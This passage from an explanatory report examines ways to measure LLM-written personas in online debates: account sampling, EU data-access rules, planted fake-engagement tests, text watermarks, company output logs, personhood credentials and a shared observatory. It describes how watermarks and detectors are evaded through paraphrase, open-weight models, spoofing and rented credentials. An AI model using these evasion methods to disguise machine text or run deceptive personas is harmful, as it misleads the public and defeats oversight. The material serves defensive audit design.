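Researchers have to decide whether to sample accounts or posts. Suppose 100 LLM personas write 10% of the posts in a debate with a million accounts. A random sample of 2,000 accounts would probably contain none of the personas, but a random sample of 2,000 posts would contain about 200 of theirs. To learn how much of what people read comes from personas, researchers would have to sample posts in proportion to their view counts, which often only the platform has.

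Until recently, researchers had no right to such records and were losing access even to public posts. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the year after Twitter ended free access. The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives researchers some rights. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

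Article 40(12) of the Act covers data that anyone can already see on a platform. Researchers apply to the platform itself. The Weizenbaum Institute found that in the first year they met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data. Article 40(4) also covers private data, such as the history of what a platform recommended to a user. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, decide who qualifies for this access. The research has to concern risks to the EU as a whole. These include harm to elections and civic discourse, so a study of fake participants should be eligible.

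Private data became accessible on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. In September, Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reported on a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller and described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

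The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but so far it has enforced only the rules on public data. It accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fined X €120 million for breaching several transparency rules. The US government is joining Elon Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission has approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

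The Act also requires large platforms to assess their own risks every year and to have outside auditors check their safeguards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the resulting documents as so long and legalistic that its publisher built an AI tool to search them. Even a platform with thorough safeguards may contain an unknown number of fake accounts, so these audits do not replace a random sample.

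The main error in such a sample would come from the examiners' judgement. An operator who gives each persona its own device and connection may fool them, so their count is best read as a minimum. A platform could also spoil the sample by leaving accounts off the list researchers draw from. To guard against this, the platform could fix a numbered list before the researchers choose their random numbers, and the researchers could check that the list includes test accounts they had opened in secret.

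This audit intrudes heavily on privacy. If 1% of 2,000 accounts are fake, strangers will have looked through the private records of 1,980 real people. Researchers can reduce the harm by working on secure computers and taking only totals away with them.

### Buying fake engagement to see what platforms catch

Auditors who plant fake accounts know which accounts are fake, so they can measure a platform's sensitivity without seeing its records. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, has run such tests since 2019. Its researchers buy likes, comments, shares and followers, then count how many the platforms remove. The centre reported that four in five of the items bought in the first test were still online after four weeks.

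*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, from autumn 2025. The researchers published 126 posts from 28 invented accounts, bought about 100,000 reactions to them from ten sellers, and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the reactions. To avoid influencing a real debate, they bought reactions only to their own posts, none of which were political.

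| Platform | Fake accounts removed within five weeks | Purchased engagement removed within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the researchers give both) |

The average removal rate for accounts was 50%, up from 13% in 2024. This average counts each platform equally. Without VKontakte, a Russian network, it would be 43%, which is still a large improvement.

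The two columns differ because a platform can delete a fake account and leave its likes in place. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but less than a third of the engagement they had delivered. An auditor therefore has to say whether a sensitivity figure refers to accounts or to their engagement.

TikTok was the only platform that discussed the results with the researchers. It removed the fake activity from a sample of posts they sent it, but similar activity on their other posts stayed up. A platform that knows which posts belong to a test can do well on those posts without improving its usual detection, so auditors should keep the list secret until they have finished measuring.

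### From a takedown count to an estimate

A platform's takedown count becomes much more informative once an auditor knows its sensitivity:

estimated total = (accounts removed − genuine accounts removed by mistake) / sensitivity

Suppose a platform removes 3,900 purchased accounts, none by mistake, and a test with planted accounts shows that it catches 39% of them. The platform then had an estimated 10,000 purchased accounts before the removals, and about 6,100 remain. If a second platform correctly removes 400 and catches 4%, its estimated total is also 10,000. Readers who saw only the takedown counts might think the first platform had almost ten times as many purchased accounts as the second.

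The estimate is less certain when sensitivity is low. If auditors plant 200 accounts and the platform catches 78 of them (39%), an estimated total of 10,000 could plausibly be as low as 8,500 or as high as 12,100. If the platform catches only 8 (4%), the range for the same estimate is roughly 5,000 to 20,000.

Both ranges assume that the platform catches each account independently. But a platform that recognises one account from a seller may recognise the rest of that seller's stock. If 200 accounts come from ten sellers, and the outcomes for accounts from the same seller have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as 19 independent accounts. The margin of error on the 39% then grows from 7 percentage points to 22. Auditors can therefore get a more precise estimate from the same number of accounts by buying from more sellers.

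The calculation also fails if the planted accounts differ from the ones the platform removed. Meta reported removing 1.1 billion Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing that number by 39% would imply that Meta missed another 1.7 billion, which is hard to reconcile with its own prevalence estimate of 5%. Many of the removed accounts probably did not last long enough to reach the market where the researchers buy accounts.

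Planted tests that use purchased accounts make platforms look worse than they are, because those accounts have already passed the checks at registration. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tried to create accounts automatically, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts at once, which a test of purchased accounts would not measure.

Carefully run personas probably bias the estimate the other way, making it too low. A fake X account cost about one euro cent in 2025, and its owner has little reason to make it convincing. TikTok also says that it monitors the resale market, which could help it find purchased accounts but not personas that an operator created privately. Suppose a platform contains 1,000 cheap accounts, of which it catches half, and 200 careful personas, of which it catches 5%. It removes 510 accounts. An auditor who planted only cheap accounts would see half of them caught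 and estimate a total of 1,020, missing 180 of the 200 careful personas.

Auditors could plant careful personas too, but these would have to talk to real people, as the University of Zurich's did on Reddit. An independent board could approve the test in advance and limit the personas to harmless subjects such as gardening. A few people at the platform who do not work on detection could know about the test, and the auditors could tell everyone involved afterward. But results from harmless subjects might not carry over to conversations about an election.

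Schroeder and colleagues instead suggest testing detectors in realistic simulations before each election. This avoids deceiving anyone, but a simulation can differ greatly from real conversations, as the simulated Telegram channels described earlier did.

Planted tests need no private data about real users, so they pose little risk to privacy, but they do pay people who sell manipulation. One seller, apparently based in Russia, took in an estimated $265,261 in two years.

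### How a watermark works

A company can also deliberately make its model's text recognisable. Abdali and colleagues explain a watermark designed by John Kirchenbauer and others. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random but is always the same after the same tokens. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the program's key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

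A person who knows nothing of the lists picks green tokens only by chance. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is how much that number typically varies by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65%.

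| Length in tokens | Green tokens expected from a person | Green tokens expected with the watermark | *z* | Chance that a person's text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 16.25 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of the length, so quadrupling the length doubles *z*. Predictable text gives weaker evidence because the model has few alternatives to choose from, as when it quotes a law.

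A watermark's false-positive rate comes from the random lists of green tokens, whereas other detectors depend on an assumption about how people write. If people start to write more like chatbots, they still won't know which tokens are green, so the watermark avoids the problem of outdated control texts. It would also keep working if machine prose matched human prose in every other way.

A watermark audit measures how much text came from models that use the watermark, so it gives a minimum for the total amount of machine-generated text. It does not distinguish LLM personas from citizens who asked a chatbot for help. It reduces privacy only slightly if the watermark identifies just the model, but much more if a company adds a code that identifies the customer.

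Rewriting is the main source of error. Suppose a paraphrase leaves 40% of the watermark's excess green tokens. At 200 tokens, *z* falls from 4.2 to 1.7, and an observer would need about 1,250 tokens to get back to 4.2. Abdali and colleagues also warn of spoofing, in which someone makes text that a company's model didn't write appear to carry the company's watermark. An opponent could use this to discredit a genuine comment.

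An operator can avoid the watermark by downloading an open-weight model and running it without the step that favours green tokens. For this reason, Abdali and colleagues consider watermarking ineffective against misuse unless all highly capable models have it.

### Europe's marking rules

The EU's AI Act now requires companies to mark the output of their generative systems in a machine-readable form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for new systems and 2 December for those already on the market. The law firm COBALT reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed several of the Act's deadlines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

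Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. This threshold exempts most social media posts and many consultation comments.

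Signatories to the code must provide a way to detect their marks, usually for free. Regulators, journalists and independent researchers may use it without volume limits. By 2 February 2027, the companies' watermark detectors must also work together, so that officials do not have to try each one separately. But *The transparency of AI-generated content* (Lomba and Sequeira Roldão, 2026) reports that only specialists will have access to detectors for text watermarks, which the code treats as less reliable. A council might therefore need a researcher's help to check its own consultation.

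Nobody yet knows how well the marks will work in practice. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no widely accepted benchmarks, so companies will at first rely on their own tests. The rules in the draft guidelines Garina describes generally did not cover spelling and grammar corrections, or platforms that only host other people's text.

### Searching a company's records

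A company that stores its model's answers can check whether a suspicious comment is among them. It can search for identical runs of words, or use software that compares meanings to find some reworded copies. Lomba and Sequeira Roldão note that the European code describes such logging as better suited to text than to images or sound. Logging is optional, however, and does not satisfy the marking duty by itself.

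The more stored answers a company searches, the more accidental matches it will find. If it keeps 10 billion answers and two unrelated texts match once in a billion comparisons, each genuine comment will match about ten answers by accident. Searching only the 1,000 answers about the same planning application makes accidental matches far rarer, although texts on one subject also resemble each other more. Very short comments will match something no matter how narrow the search is.

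An AI company's records can reveal more than a watermark because they show which customer received each answer. If 500 comments under different names all match answers from one customer's account, that is strong evidence of coordination. The customer's instructions may also show whether the 500 people are invented or clients of an authorised agent.

As with watermarks, the number of matches, minus accidental ones, gives a minimum estimate of the amount of machine text. Dividing that number by the participating companies' market share would not give the total, because operators who want to hide will choose a model that leaves no records with a company. They can also use such a model to rewrite an answer from a commercial chatbot. Abdali and colleagues consider matching text against a database of model output impractical because the database would be expensive and would have to include new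 output from every model.

To run such searches, companies have to keep conversations that many people would like them to delete. An employer who received an anonymous complaint could also submit it for a search to find out which member of staff had drafted it with a chatbot. A company could prevent this by refusing to check single texts and reporting only totals, such as how many of 10,000 comments matched and how many customers they came from. Auditors would then have to trust the company's count, or test it by planting some of the model's answers among the comments.

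### Personhood credentials

A website could admit only participants who prove they are real people, instead of looking for false ones. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed doing this with what they call personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential, then gives them a secret digital key. When the person joins a website, their phone proves that it holds a valid key without revealing which one, and creates a pseudonym for that site.

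If the same person tries to join again, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the site can refuse them. Another site receives a different pseudonym, so the two sites cannot tell that they share a member. The issuer cannot see where people use their credentials.

Limiting the number of accounts per credential caps how many each person can open. If a site allows one account per credential, an operator with 50 credentials can have at most 50 accounts. The cap is looser if several issuers each give the same person a credential. It does not show who wrote a comment, because a credential holder can paste in a chatbot's text or let software run the account. It also gives only the maximum number of personas an operator could have with a given supply of credentials, not an estimate of how many exist.

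An operator can expand that supply by borrowing, renting or stealing credentials. At the 2025 price, 2,000 fake X accounts cost about €26, whereas 2,000 personas would cost €40,000 if each credential cost €20 to rent. That would deter a student with a script, but perhaps not an industry that faces an expensive new law. People who rent out a credential for a consultation cannot comment under it, but this does not matter to somebody who never meant to comment.

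Issuers can make lending harder by requiring holders to confirm their identity regularly, perhaps with a face scan, but a willing lender can do this whenever the operator asks. The privacy protections also make sales harder to detect. If sites can't connect a credential's uses across them, nobody will notice that the same 2,000 credentials keep supporting one company's campaigns.

Requiring a credential would prevent some real people from taking part. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no formal identity documents, and that biometric checks bring privacy risks. In the earlier consultation with 9,900 real commenters and 100 LLM personas, if 5% of the real people have no credential, the requirement would exclude 495 of them to stop at most 100 personas. The excluded people may also share views, especially if the consultation concerns migrants or homelessness.

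The cryptography provides only limited anonymity if the proof reveals who issued the credential and that issuer has few members. If it has 40, the commenter is known to be one of those 40 people. A government that controls the only issuer could refuse credentials to its critics. If most websites required a credential, people could hardly speak publicly online without first registering. A consultation can avoid some of these harms by making the credential optional and treating comments without one like anonymous comments.

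### A shared observatory

Most of these audits cover one company at a time, but an operator may use one company's model to write posts for four platforms. In a preprint of their article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues propose a UN-backed "AI Influence Observatory". Platforms and AI companies would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and independent research groups would add their own reports. The observatory would quickly warn the public about each incident, rating how sure it was of the source and how much harm it expected, and would keep a public database of verified incidents.

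Combining evidence across platforms can expose a campaign that no single platform would detect. Suppose a campaign raises a measure of coordination by 1.5 standard deviations on each of four platforms, which happens by chance about once in 15 tries on any one platform. If the platforms' results are independent, the combined score is 3 standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in 740 tries. But an observatory that checked 10,000 topics a month at that threshold would raise about 13 false alarms, and many genuine campaigns also use four platforms.

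The database would have the same selection bias as takedown reports. It could support a rough capture-recapture estimate if it also recorded where each lead came from, which Schroeder and colleagues do not propose.

Companies could weaken the observatory by staying out, and operators would then move to their services. Governments could also weaken it through its board, which Schroeder and colleagues want delegates from member states to share with technologists and civil society groups. Some of those states may run influence operations themselves. Barring delegates from voting on cases involving their own country would help, but allies could still protect each other.

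Privacy limits what the companies can share. To discover that one person runs accounts on two platforms, they have to compare something that identifies the person, such as a phone number. Scrambling the numbers first gives little protection if everyone uses the same public formula, because a computer can scramble every possible number and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this, but the companies then have to trust whoever holds the key not to recover the numbers.

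### If text no longer gives anything away

If machine text eventually became indistinguishable from human text to anyone without a company's keys or records, the effect would differ greatly from one audit to another.

| Audit | Does it survive? | What it could still measure | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of accounts | Yes, if examiners can use private records as well as posts | The share of accounts, posts or views that is fake | Operators who keep devices and connections separate; platforms that supply incomplete lists |
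| Planted tests | Yes | The share of planted accounts that a platform catches | Platforms that recognise the test; operators unlike the planted accounts |
| Watermarks | Yes, for long and lightly edited text from participating companies | A minimum for machine text | Anyone who rewrites the text or runs an open-weight model |
| Company records | Yes, for text that a participating company has stored | A minimum for machine text, and how many customers produced it | Anyone who rewrites the text or runs an open-weight model |
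| Personhood credentials | Yes, since they never depended on text | The most accounts that a given number of credentials allows | Operators who rent, borrow or steal credentials |
| AI Influence Observatory | Partly, depending on the evidence that its members send | Verified incidents, and perhaps a rough total | Companies that stay out; governments that obstruct it |
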